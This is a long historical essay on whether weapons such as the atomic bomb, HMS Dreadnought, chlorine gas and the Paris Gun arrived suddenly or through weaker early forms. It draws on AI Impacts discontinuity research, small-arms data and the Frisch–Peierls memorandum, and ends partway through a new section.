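# Whether Some Weapons Can Only Be Built at Full Power: Sudden and Gradual Development of Weapons Technologies

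## What it would mean for a weapon to have no weaker early form

Most weapons start out poor and improve gradually. A typical example is the hand cannon, a short metal tube that a soldier loaded with powder and a ball. Around 1350 it fired one shot every two minutes to an effective range of 25 metres, while a longbow managed five shots a minute at 75 metres, according to *Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019). Firearms eventually replaced the bow after many improvements. The atomic bomb had no comparable early stage. The United States tested the first one in New Mexico in July 1945. It released as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT by the long-accepted estimate, or nearly 25,000 tons according to *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021). Weight for weight, it was thousands of times as powerful as any chemical explosive.

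The contrast raises the question of whether some weapons lack an intermediate form, meaning a working version built before the mature weapon and clearly weaker than it. Rival states that see an intermediate form are warned and have time to copy the weapon, defend against it or negotiate over it. Much of the recent writing on the subject comes from people who study artificial intelligence and wanted to know how well the atomic bomb's history applies to other technologies. They often mean different things when they say that the bomb had no weak form.

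### Three claims

Three claims need separating:

- (a) A weak version is physically impossible.
- (b) A weak version is possible but no cheaper or easier to make than a strong one, so nobody builds it first.
- (c) A weak version is possible and easier, but haste, secrecy or lack of demand led the builders to skip it.

If claim (a) is true, it applies to every builder at any time. Claim (b) depends on costs, which change. Claim (c) depends on the circumstances of a particular project, so another country in less of a hurry might take the step that the first one skipped. The claims also require different evidence. A single working example of a weak version would refute (a), even if it were built decades after the strong one. Testing (b) requires knowing what the weak version would have cost, and testing (c) requires records of what the builders considered and dropped.

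### The arithmetic of a threshold

The usual argument for (a) starts from the fact that a nuclear explosion is a chain reaction, a process in which each event triggers further events of the same kind. The multiplication factor, written *k*, is the average number of new events that each event triggers. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a textbook chapter on reactors, defines it for the nuclear case as the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. If a process starts with *N* events and *k* stays constant, the number of events after *n* rounds is *N* × *k*ⁿ. Starting from 1,000 events, three values of *k* that lie close together give very different results:

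| Multiplication factor | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 817 | 133 | fewer than 1 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.02 | 1,219 | 7,245 | about 400 billion |

Over 100 rounds, a factor of 0.98 shrinks the process to about 13 percent of its starting size, a factor of 1.00 keeps it level, and a factor of 1.02 multiplies it about sevenfold. A factor of 1 is a threshold, which is a level of some quantity below which a device does nothing useful and above which it works. The threshold gets sharper as the number of rounds increases.

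Larger values of *k* give much faster growth. With *k* at 2, a single fission leads to about 10²⁴ fissions after 80 rounds. The total over all rounds is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, close to the number of atoms in a kilogram of plutonium, which the nuclear weapons historian Wellerstein (2015), in *Critical mass*, puts at 2.5 × 10²⁴. Wellerstein counts 50 to 80 rounds in a kiloton-range explosion, each lasting on the order of a nanosecond.

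In a bomb, the events are fissions, in which heavy atomic nuclei split, and neutrons carry the reaction from one nucleus to the next. A nucleus of uranium-235 releases 2.5 neutrons on average when it splits. Some escape through the surface of the metal, and others are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. If two neutrons in five cause another fission, *k* is exactly 1. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape for *k* to reach 1. A larger lump of the same shape has less surface for its volume, so a larger share of the neutrons hit nuclei, and at a certain size *k* reaches 1. The mass of the lump at that size is the critical mass, the least fissile material that can keep a nuclear chain reaction going in a given arrangement. The Department of Energy's *critical mass*, part of the American government's history of the wartime bomb programme, lists density, purity and design among the factors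 that change it, and Wellerstein warns against looking up "the" critical mass of uranium as if there were only one.

A weapon that works only above a threshold can still have a weak version, because the effect just past the threshold may be small. Wellerstein writes that a ball of uranium that barely reaches its critical mass would probably blow itself a few feet apart and irradiate anyone nearby, after which the reaction would stop. Intermediate yields are also possible. If the number of fissions doubles in each round, a reaction that stops ten rounds early releases about a thousandth of the energy. Physicists use the word "fizzle" for an explosion that stops early and so releases far less energy than its designers intended.

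### The claims applied to the bomb

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, written for the research group AI Impacts, nevertheless came close to claim (a). She thought the chain reaction ruled out a weak first bomb that used its energy very badly. A less explosive bomb would have to contain less fissile material, be smaller or hold together less well, and each of these changes reduces the number of neutrons that hit another nucleus, until the explosion does not start at all. Jet-powered cars, which she used as a comparison, did improve on their rivals gradually. The first to beat piston-engined cars were only slightly faster, although jets were capable of much more. In her view, people could have known about nuclear reactions for centuries, and spent a little on them every year, without ever producing a nuclear weapon slightly better than TNT.

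Taken literally, claim (a) is false of the bomb. Grace called her guesses speculative, and a reader objected in a comment on the essay that nuclear weapons can be almost arbitrarily small. The United States later developed one with a yield of about ten tons. Wellerstein, asked about the smallest conceivable weapon, also knew of no theoretical lower limit, only practical difficulties and poor economics.

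Much of Grace's argument still holds as claim (b). A reply to the objection argued explicitly that a small weapon might as well not exist if it costs as much as a large one, or more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that making nuclear weapons weaker or less reliable doesn't really make them cheaper. The main reason is the fissile material. Producing it took 80 percent of the budget of the wartime Manhattan Project, by Wellerstein's figure, and even a weak bomb needs enough of it to keep a chain reaction going. Grace compared the effect on spending to buying toothpaste. Someone who can buy it only by the bucket will probably buy the bucket and be glad of it, but the same bucket is a bad deal once the shop sells small tubes. A weapon with no cheap small version may therefore attract a very large investment all at once, and that investment makes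 the weapon's arrival more abrupt.

Korzekwa (2022), also of AI Impacts, states claim (c) most clearly in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. He found that the first version of a new device almost always has very little practical use. The first nuclear weapon was the clearest exception he knew, which he attributed to the Manhattan Project needing a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce material. Without those pressures, he thought, its scientists would probably have built at least one test device first, most likely useless as a weapon.

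A critic disagreed sharply in the comments on the copy of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The critic argued that fissile material was so hard to obtain, and critical mass so firm a constraint, that a lower-yield test device was neither practical nor desirable. Korzekwa answered that the easier device would probably have been much larger and heavier, and not much weaker. This is a considerable concession, because it leaves (b) unrefuted for explosive power and limits (c) to size and weight, and so to whether the first device would have fitted on an aircraft.

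The laser was his better example. He argued that its advantage over older light sources was at least as great as the bomb's over chemical explosives, but the first laser was not very useful. Trying again cost little, so nobody had to get it right the first time. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb cost about a billion dollars, and at that price engineers do not work by trial and error. Scarcity of material thus supports both claims, because it makes a weak bomb a poor use of the material and discourages the crude experiments that come first in most other fields.

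As for what could produce a jump at all, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a survey of 37 technological trends, mentions three possible causes:

- a threshold in the mechanism, such as critical mass;
- a gap between two energy sources, such as chemical and nuclear reactions;
- a minimum on one quantity that a machine must meet before another quantity counts. An aircraft without the range to cross an ocean sets no record for crossing it, however fast it flies.

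In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) argues that most of the atomic bomb's jump in power came from the energy gap between nuclear and chemical reactions, rather than from the critical-mass threshold. She distinguishes the sudden change in a pile of fissile material as it passes its critical mass from sudden progress in explosives as a technology. Ordinary explosives also work by chain reactions, she points out, and they improved slowly. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, so even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily stronger from then until 1945, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The threshold may still explain why nobody saw any intermediate steps.

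### What is gradual and what is sudden

Some disagreements about suddenness arise because people are watching different things. At least four can change at different rates: the work and material that builders put in, the device's performance, its military effect, and what rivals can see of it.

Work and material can accumulate steadily while a weapon's performance stays at zero. Half a critical mass is expensive to produce but does not explode. The people running the factories see regular progress before the first test, even though there have been no explosions.

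A weapon's military effect can grow much less or much more abruptly than its performance. Several commenters on Christiano's post pointed out that for some years after 1945 the United States had few atomic bombs and only slow aircraft to carry them, so the huge jump in the bomb's power did not bring an equal jump in what the country could do to a well-defended enemy. Another commenter argued that although fighter aircraft and tanks improved gradually, suddenly giving one side four years of progress in either would have reversed the outcome of the Second World War. Levinthal's *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998) traces wireless communication from Heinrich Hertz's early experiments to the mobile telephone and concludes that the critical event is the application of an existing technology to a new domain, rather than a change in the technology itself. A weapon that has improved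 by small steps for decades can therefore suddenly upset a military balance when someone finds a new use for it.

How much rivals see of a weapon's development depends on secrecy and on whether they know what to look for. A weapon developed in secret may pass through a dozen intermediate forms and still seem sudden to them. A widely known failed test gives them warning even if no weak version ever enters service.

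### Why the measure can decide the answer

Even when only performance matters, we still have to choose how to measure it. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity, a jump in some measure of performance, by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to cover it. For explosives, one obvious measure is the relative effectiveness factor, the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of weight of a given explosive. In Grace's round figures, this factor rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, which is two doublings, and then to about 4,500 with the atomic bomb in 1945. That jump is eleven more doublings, which would have taken some 5,500 years at the earlier rate of 500 years per doubling. In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, AI Impacts fitted a trend to its own data and got about 7,000 years.

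The same study found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. Making one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of actual TNT cost a little over $10,000. Both figures are uncertain, because the nuclear one rests on an anecdote about a $25 million bomb and the TNT one leaves out casings and the other parts of a munition. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a jump in cost-effectiveness equal to thousands of years of progress.

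As with nuclear weapons, how weak the early form of a technology looks can depend on the measure. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry 98 words. For a short message it was much faster than a ship, which took more than a week, but Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. The hand cannon had a shorter range and a slower rate of fire than the longbow, but in the data of Kott and colleagues its ball travelled about three times as fast as an arrow.

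Korzekwa's critic on LessWrong took this as a reason to distrust the whole exercise, arguing that if analysts can choose the measure and the period afterwards, they will always find some smooth curve, so a finding that progress was continuous explains nothing. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to anyone looking for jumps. Analysts can avoid the problem by choosing a measure that fits their purpose before they look at the data. Cost per ton matters to a government deciding how to spend a fixed bombing budget, and power relative to weight matters to an air force whose aircraft can lift only so much. One of Christiano's commenters preferred to measure the time needed to destroy a target. By that measure the bomb was a jump regardless of its cost, because a single aircraft on a single mission could now do to a city what had previously taken a campaign.

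## Before 1939: small steps, weak first versions and a few jumps

Guns and chemical explosives have some of the longest records of any weapons still in use, which makes them useful for studying the ordinary pattern that the atomic bomb broke. Both improved slowly, but the evidence that they improved smoothly is weaker than it first appears. The battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, poison gas in 1915 and the Paris Gun in 1918 seemed to arrive all at once.

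### Eight centuries of small arms

Kott and colleagues, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, gathered data on more than 120 weapons that a single foot soldier can operate, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. For each weapon they recorded the speed of the projectile as it leaves the weapon (*V*, in metres per second), the maximum effective range (*D*, in metres), the mass of the projectile (*M*, in kilograms) and the maximum rate of fire (*R*, in shots per minute). None of these attributes rises regularly over the whole period. The researchers therefore searched for a combination that does, and settled on this score:

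1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × *V*² × *D*²·³⁵ × *M*⁰·⁶¹ × *R*⁰·³⁹

Doubling the range multiplies the score by about five and doubling the speed multiplies it by four, while doubling the rate of fire adds only about 30 percent. The score rises faster than exponentially, so its yearly percentage growth keeps increasing. On the fitted curve, its doubling time fell from about 120 years around 1350 to 35 years around 1722 and less than 23 years by 2008.

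| Weapon | Projectile (g) | Speed (m/s) | Range (m) | Shots per minute | Energy (joules) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow (1180) | 102 | 47 | 75 | 5 | 113 | 29 |
| Hand cannon (1350) | 38 | 149 | 25 | 0.5 | 422 | 5 |
| Harquebus (1455) | 28 | 240 | 50 | 1 | 801 | 70 |
| Brown Bess musket (1722) | 32 | 457 | 75 | 3 | 3,352 | 1,100 |
| M27 assault rifle (2008) | 4 | 900 | 550 | 700 | 1,661 | 1.1 million |

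The energy column comes from each projectile's mass and speed, and the score column from the researchers' formula. The hand cannon scores about a sixth as much as the longbow and about a third of what the fitted curve gives for 1350, so gunpowder entered infantry warfare well below the level bows had reached. A century later, the harquebus, an early shoulder gun, scored higher than the longbow but still had a shorter range and a slower rate of fire. Even the Brown Bess, the British army's standard musket for more than a century, only equalled the longbow's range 540 years after the longbow, and it fired fewer shots per minute.

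Soldiers had reasons to use such a poor weapon. The hand cannon's ball carried nearly four times the energy of an arrow. Archers also needed years of practice, and the score leaves out training and price. A weak first version can survive if it does one thing that some buyer needs, and sales then allowed gunsmiths to improve the hand cannon. Nobody could have started by selling half a critical mass of uranium and improved the weapon from there.

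### How far to trust the smooth curve

A smooth curve over 800 years looks like strong evidence that weapons improve without jumps. It would be stronger if the researchers had chosen the measure first and then found that it rose smoothly. They did the reverse, adjusting the weights of the four attributes until the combination followed a regular curve. They tried five curves, and each one produced its own set of weights:

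| Assumed pattern of growth | Share of variation explained (R²) | BIC (lower is better) | Forecasting error | Weight on rate of fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth | 0.942 | −303 | 13.3% | 0.02 |
| Growth rate rising in a straight line | 0.955 | −326 | 11.2% | 0.39 |
| Growth rate rising with the square of time | 0.950 | −315 | 17.9% | 0.92 |
| Growth rate rising exponentially | 0.955 | −318 | 11.4% | 0.37 |
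| Constant growth, with a faster rate after 1832 | 0.961 | −334 | 15.3% | 0.65 |

Kott and colleagues preferred the model in which the growth rate rises in a straight line. It has few parameters and the smallest forecasting error, which measures how well someone with only the data available in 1800 or 1900 could have predicted later weapons. But the model with a break in 1832 fits best on both R² and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The researchers took that year from John Lienhard, who argued in 1979 that the pace of technological change had shifted drastically then. They thought the break plausible for small arms because the percussion cap, the Minié ball and the Dreyse gun appeared between the 1820s and the 1840s. Together these inventions made infantry firearms more reliable, more accurate and faster to load. In the journal version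 of the study, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021), in *Anticipating the Next Technology*, acknowledge that the five models differ "relatively little" in how well they fit. The data therefore do not show whether progress in small arms accelerated gradually for eight centuries or changed pace abruptly in the nineteenth century.

The separate attributes look much less regular than the score. Muzzle energy rose about thirtyfold from the longbow to the Brown Bess, then fell by half because modern bullets are light. Range did not improve between the longbow and the Brown Bess, but it reached 270 metres with the Berdan rifle of 1870 and 550 metres with the M27. By the formula, the gain in range accounts for a factor of about 100 in the score's thousandfold rise from the Brown Bess to the M27. The smooth curve combines a long period when projectiles mostly became faster with a shorter one when soldiers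 could hit targets much farther away.

The record also looks smoother because the researchers left out any weapon that needs more than one person to operate it. This excludes the crew-served machine guns of the late nineteenth century, an obvious place to look for a jump. The change from musket to rifle seems to have been less abrupt than its reputation suggests. Grace checked whether breech-loading rifles, which are loaded from the rear of the barrel, caused a jump in rate of fire, and found that other guns of the time fired about as fast. She did not test a measure that combines several features.

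Still, the study rules out a weapon thousands of times better than its predecessors, since one would stand out under any of the five sets of weights and none does. Jumps of threefold or even tenfold are harder to exclude, because the scores span a factor of more than 100,000 and the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold jump looks small.

Kott (2020) went further in *Toward universal laws of technology evolution*, looking for a single regularity covering foot soldiers, cavalry and artillery from 1300 to 2015. In the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, he wrote that even very different technologies form "a surprisingly steady, law-like trajectory". But according to Defense One's *This Formula Predicts Soldier Firepower in 2050* (2019), he acknowledged that the model cannot anticipate advances, in directed energy for example, that might change the historical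 course of weapons. The regularity therefore helps little with the case that matters most here, a weapon based on a new physical principle.

### Chemical explosives

Explosives improved far more slowly than guns. Their relative effectiveness factor rose about fourfold in the thousand years or so before the atomic bomb, or an average of little more than 0.1% a year. AI Impacts measures this rise from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, which it takes as the strongest chemical explosive of the period.

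Nobody has shown that the rise was even. AI Impacts left out many improvements between 800 and 1942 because they would not have changed its estimate for the atomic bomb, and it did not look for earlier jumps. The general history suggests there was at least one. Gunpowder remained the only important military explosive for centuries. In 1847 the Italian chemist Ascanio Sobrero made nitroglycerine, which has about three times gunpowder's effect by weight. Nitroglycerine also detonates and shatters what is around it, whereas gunpowder burns and pushes, so for breaking rock or steel the change was larger than the energy figures imply.

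However, the slow trend limits the size of any jump, because if the strongest explosive is about four times as strong as the weakest, no single step can have been more than fourfold. These explosives all release energy by rearranging atoms into different molecules, and the energy available from doing so varies within narrow limits. An explosive could be new, dangerous to handle and commercially important without being many times stronger than the last one. Nitroglycerine changed mining and engineering, but armies could not safely fill shells with high explosives until more stable ones were developed.

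### HMS Dreadnought

The Royal Navy's HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906 with ten 12-inch guns, while earlier British battleships had four. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines, which drove it at 21 knots instead of about 18. Later battleships of its type were called "dreadnoughts", and earlier battleships became known as "pre-dreadnoughts".

Almost every part of the design had a precedent. In 1897 the engineer Charles Parsons had shown how fast turbines could drive a ship when his small vessel *Turbinia* outran the navy's patrol boats at a fleet review, and the navy had since tried turbines in destroyers and a cruiser. In 1903 the Italian naval architect Vittorio Cuniberti published a proposal for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns. In March 1905, seven months before Britain laid down *Dreadnought*, the United States Congress authorised two battleships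 with eight 12-inch guns each. Japan began a ship designed to carry twelve 12-inch guns, but too few were available, so it received a mixture of 12-inch and 10-inch guns.

Britain's two *Lord Nelson*-class battleships were also an intermediate step towards the new type. Begun before *Dreadnought*, they kept four 12-inch guns but replaced the usual smaller secondary guns with ten 9.2-inch guns. The navy diverted heavy guns and turrets intended for them to *Dreadnought* to finish it quickly, so they entered service about two years after it. Completion dates alone therefore make the design change look more sudden than it was.

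By the usual measures of a ship, *Dreadnought* was a moderate step. Compared with the *Lord Nelson* class, it could fire eight heavy guns to one side instead of four, was about a sixth faster and displaced less than a fifth more. AI Impacts lists an earlier British warship, the armoured HMS *Warrior* of 1860, as a moderate jump in the size of Royal Navy ships, but has no entry for *Dreadnought*. The omission proves little, because the survey's data on ship size end in the 1860s, as Grace mentions, and because *Dreadnought* was important for reasons other than its size.

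HMS Dreadnought seemed revolutionary because navies judge their fleets against those of their rivals. A moderately better battleship could choose the range of an engagement and fire twice the weight of heavy shells, which lowered the value of every older battleship, including Britain's own many ships. Britain had also built it in little more than a year. Germany laid down its first dreadnoughts in 1907 and had one in service by October 1909. It also had to enlarge the Kiel Canal so that such ships could pass through, which took until 1914.

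*Dreadnought* changed what governments built much more than it changed any battle. It did not fight at Jutland in 1916, the only major battle between dreadnought fleets. Its only notable success was ramming and sinking a German submarine in 1915, by which time newer ships with larger guns had outclassed it. Its lead lasted less than three years, about as long as a well-funded rival needed to build a ship from components it already understood.

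### Poison gas

The German chlorine attack near Ypres on 22 April 1915 was the first gas attack to break a defended line. The cloud drifted over French and Algerian troops, and many fled, leaving a gap about four miles wide. Weaker gas weapons had already been in use for eight months, although the attack looked like the arrival of a new weapon at full strength.

French soldiers brought tear-gas grenades, a police weapon, to the front in August 1914. In October, German artillery fired shells containing an irritant at Neuve-Chapelle, with so little effect that the troops under fire seem not to have noticed it. A larger German irritant attack on Russian forces in January 1915 failed in the cold. Under a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899, many states, including Germany and France, had already promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases.

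These weak versions gave the Allies almost no practical warning. A weak attack can go unnoticed, and a failed one may suggest that the whole approach is useless. Shortly before Ypres, the French also captured a German deserter who described the planned gas attack and carried a simple mask, but senior commanders did little about it. The case shows that rivals can be unprepared for a mature weapon even when weaker versions came first.

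The move from irritants to chlorine sharply changed the effect on soldiers, because irritants were meant to drive them out of cover and chlorine could kill them. But industry had used chlorine for bleaching for more than a century, and German chemical firms already made it in quantity. Its use as a weapon in April 1915 fits Levinthal's argument that the critical event is often the application of an old technology to a new domain.

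Germany gained little from the surprise. Its commanders had treated the attack as a trial and kept too few reserves nearby to push through the gap. Allied troops had improvised masks within days. Britain made its own chlorine attack at Loos in September, but some of the gas drifted back over British trenches. Both sides then moved to more dangerous agents, phosgene later in 1915 and mustard gas in 1917, while masks and training improved. Gas made the fighting more miserable but did not decide the war. It caused more than a million casualties, though the usual estimate of about 90,000 deaths is roughly one percent of all military deaths.

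### The Paris Gun

Of the three weapons, the Paris Gun is the strongest candidate for a measured jump. From March to August 1918, Germany used several of these very long guns to shell Paris from up to 75 miles away. Their shells reached an altitude of about 26 miles (42.3 kilometres), higher than any human-made object had gone before. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) counts this jump as 227 years of progress at the earlier rate.

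Grace gives the previous altitude record as around one mile, which would make the increase about 25-fold, but that figure is much too low. A balloon had carried two people to 7.28 kilometres, about four and a half miles, in 1803, and French instrument balloons reached some 15 kilometres in the 1890s. The Paris Gun's direct ancestor, a German naval gun of 1914 known as "Max", sent shells to between 10 and 17 kilometres, depending on the calculation. The increase over the highest earlier object was therefore closer to two and a half times. The mistake does not affect the estimate of 227 years, which starts from 17 kilometres.

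Gaps in the records may still explain part of the jump. AI Impacts did not thoroughly verify its altitude data and says it could easily have missed other military guns from between 1900 and 1918. But it argues that even if shell altitudes had risen steadily over the four years after 1914, each year would have brought more than 50 years of progress at the old rate.

The same altitude data contain a much larger jump, of 1,032 years, for a balloon that reached 4 kilometres in June 1784. Records show weaker versions before it. The first person to go up in a hot-air balloon, in October 1783, rose 24 metres on a tether, and others reached 1,000 metres in November and 2,700 metres in December. Ballooning had a full set of intermediate forms, but they were only weeks or months apart, so anyone who waited for a weak version before preparing for a strong one would have had less than a year.

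The Germans designed the Paris Gun for range at the expense of almost everything else. Each shell weighed 106 kilograms but contained only 7 kilograms of TNT, so all the shells they fired, at most 367, carried about 2.6 tonnes in total. The guns were too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city, and each barrel wore out after 65 shots and had to go back to the factory. The bombardment killed about 250 people, 91 of them in a single church on Good Friday, and frightened thousands into leaving Paris, but it had no noticeable effect on the war.

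Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If she is right, intermediate guns were possible, but few customers wanted one that could barely reach a distant city and do little damage there. The jump would then have come from a change in demand, as in claim (c). The record of artillery ranges partly supports her. German guns had shelled Dunkirk from about 22 miles, and by 1917 from about 28, so builders had been extending range in smaller steps until the prospect of hitting Paris justified a very large one. Measuring the jump by altitude exaggerates how sudden it was, because nobody had been trying to make shells go high. The shells rose so far only because thinner air let them travel farther.

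## 1939 to 1945: why the first fission bombs were already powerful

H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), three decades before anyone built one, but his bombs released their energy slowly. In *Chapter the Second: The Last War*, airmen drop lumps of an invented element called Carolinum, which Wells calls a "continuing explosive". Each lump melts into the ground and burns there for weeks, months or years, giving off half of its remaining energy every seventeen days. Scientific American's May 1914 review traced the idea to *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909) by the chemist Frederick Soddy. Radioactive substances release energy as they decay, and Wells imagined making them do it faster. According to Gizmodo's *The Lawyer and the Scientist Who Predicted the Atomic Bomb in 1915*, he gave his bombs no more explosive force than a conventional high explosive.

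A bomb's power depends heavily on how fast it releases its energy. Uranium releases about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT if all of its nuclei split. If Carolinum held that much energy, a fully active kilogram with a half period of seventeen days would release the energy of about eight kilograms of TNT in its first second, enough for a terrible fire but only a small explosion. A real fission bomb releases nearly all of its energy in less than a millionth of a second.

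In the summer of 1939, after the discovery of fission, well-informed people still expected the first uranium bomb to be weak or too heavy to carry by air. Winston Churchill, then outside the government, warned the British cabinet not to take German threats of a uranium weapon too seriously. On the advice of the physicist Frederick Lindemann, he wrote that such an explosive might be as good as existing ones but was probably not much more dangerous. Lindemann expected the uranium to blow itself apart in a mild detonation as soon as it began to release energy. Albert Einstein took the possibility more seriously when he wrote to President Roosevelt that August, but he thought a ship would have to deliver the bomb, as the Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb* recounts.

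### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham. Frisch had worked out with his aunt, Lise Meitner, what happens when a uranium nucleus splits, and Peierls had published a formula for critical mass in 1939 without putting numbers into it. According to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Most earlier calculations had dealt with the natural metal, in which the common form, uranium-238, absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to continue.

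In March Frisch and Peierls, in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, told the British government that a bomb of separated uranium-235 could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They also worked out what would happen in several less favourable cases:

| Case | What Frisch and Peierls expected |
|---|---|
| Uranium-235 slightly below the critical size | No explosion; "entirely safe and harmless" |
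| A chain reaction that depends on slow neutrons | About as much energy as ordinary high explosive |
| A bomb that goes off when only just critical | Far less energy than intended, but enough to destroy the bomb |
| A bomb with 1 kilogram of uranium-235 | About 500 times less than a 5-kilogram bomb, but "still formidable" |
| A bomb with 5 kilograms of uranium-235 | As much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite |

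Only the first case has no explosion. The next three are weak nuclear explosions, but Frisch and Peierls did not reject all of them.

Lindemann's forecast was about right for a chain reaction that relies on slow neutrons, but the first fission bombs relied on fast ones. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed. Ordinary uranium can sustain a chain reaction only if another material, such as graphite, first slows them down, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235 before uranium-238 absorbs them. Slowing them takes time, and Frisch and Peierls estimated that the number of neutrons would need at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of about 2.7. After roughly one such period, the reaction would burst its container and scatter the uranium, having released only a few times the energy needed to break the container. In pure uranium-235, where fast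 neutrons sustain the reaction, the same growth would take about four billionths of a second, which is 25,000 times faster.

Frisch and Peierls treated a barely critical bomb as a malfunction. If the reaction started when the uranium had only just become critical, the neutrons would multiply slowly and the explosion would be much weaker. They thought builders could easily keep such failures to about one bomb in a hundred. They did not consider the problem serious, because even a failure would destroy the bomb.

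The Frisch–Peierls memorandum suggested 1 kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb. If 5 kilograms gave several thousand tons, 1 kilogram would have given something like ten tons. That is not far above the strength of the largest conventional bomb of the war, the British Grand Slam, whose filling was worth about six and a half tons of TNT. The memorandum therefore described an intermediate form fairly clearly, five years before the first test.

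The Frisch-Peierls memorandum also gives the reason for skipping small bombs. A larger charge loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so the reaction grows faster and uses up more of the material before the bomb flies apart. By the memorandum's figures, five 1-kilogram bombs would contain as much uranium as one 5-kilogram bomb but together release a hundredth of the energy. Comparing energy somewhat understates the damage the small bombs would do, because blast damage grows more slowly than energy. *What if the Trinity test had failed?* (Wellerstein, 2020) gives the usual rule that the reach of the blast grows with the cube root of the yield, so the damaged area grows with the two-thirds power. With 500 times the energy of one small bomb, the large bomb would damage about 63 times the area, so five small bombs would still damage only about 8 percent as much area as the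 large one.

This is weaker than claim (b), which says that a weak bomb takes as many resources to build as a strong one. By the memorandum's figures, a weak bomb would have needed only a fifth as much uranium, so a country with very little uranium-235 might have chosen to build one first.

However, Frisch and Peierls badly underestimated the critical mass, putting it at about 600 grams. Reed gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms. They had overestimated how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235 by a factor of about three, which made the critical radius about three times too small. Because mass depends on the cube of the radius, this error alone made the critical mass nearly thirty times too small, and other rough inputs account for the rest. With the correct figure, the 1-kilogram bomb would not work, because even the weakest bomb needs far more material than Frisch and Peierls had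 allowed for their strongest practical one.

The mistake made the project look easier to start and hide. Frisch and Peierls wrote that a German separation plant might be too small to attract attention. They also warned that Britain could not wait for evidence of a German bomb, since separating enough uranium would take several months even in the best case. They thought a rival would get no useful warning from a weaker weapon. In fact, the plants were enormous. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, described a 59,000-acre site in Tennessee, with about 79,000 people building and running it. He also reported that Soviet agents had been seeking information about the project since early 1943.

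The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. MAUD Committee (1941) raised the estimate of the material needed to about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) and the expected effect to the equivalent of 1,800 tons of TNT. The committee said an outstanding difficulty was that "the main principle cannot be tested on a small scale", because even a bomb of the minimum size would take a great deal of time and money. This is close to claim (b), and it was made by people deciding whether to build the weapon. They still recommended going ahead. Their draft reached Washington in July 1941, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits it with turning round an American effort that had been making little progress.

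### The energy gap

The MAUD Committee could accept a large error in the critical size because so much energy was available. A calculation for the Nagasaki bomb shows how much of that energy a bomb can fail to release and still be thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

1. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium releases 80.6 million megajoules, in the table that Grace reproduces, and a kilogram of TNT releases 4.6. The ratio is about 17.5 million, so a kilogram that splits completely is worth 17,500 tons of TNT. Plutonium, which the Nagasaki bomb used, gives nearly the same.
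2. The National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, gives the yield of a Nagasaki-type bomb as about 21,000 tons. That corresponds to about 1.2 kilograms of plutonium actually splitting.
3. The whole bomb weighed about 10,000 pounds, or 4,540 kilograms. The plutonium that split was therefore about one part in 3,800 of the weight.
4. Dividing 17.5 million by 3,800 gives about 4,600, close to the relative effectiveness factor of 4,500 that Grace uses.

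Most of the loss came from the weight of everything in the bomb other than plutonium, and the rest came from the bomb blowing apart before most of its plutonium had split. The bomb released only one part in 3,800 of the possible energy per kilogram, but this was still more than two thousand times as much as the best chemical explosive.

A bomb of this weight would have done no better than TNT if the amount of plutonium that split had been 4,600 times smaller, about a quarter of a gram. That is physically possible, because fissions double in each round and the reaction would only have to stop about twelve rounds early. But those twelve rounds pass in a tiny fraction of a second, so a builder who wanted a nuclear bomb only slightly better than TNT would have had to stop the reaction within a narrow interval near the end.

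A different fuel could not have reached the middle of the range either. In Grace's table, the chemical source with the most energy per kilogram is hydrogen, at 142 megajoules. The nuclear source with the least is the radioactive decay of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at about 584,000, and the table lists nothing between them. Chemical explosives are near the bottom of the chemical range. Petrol holds nearly ten times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, but it uses oxygen from the surrounding air, while an explosive has to contain its own. An explosive a hundred times as strong as TNT would therefore have had to be a very inefficient nuclear one.

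### What advanced by steps

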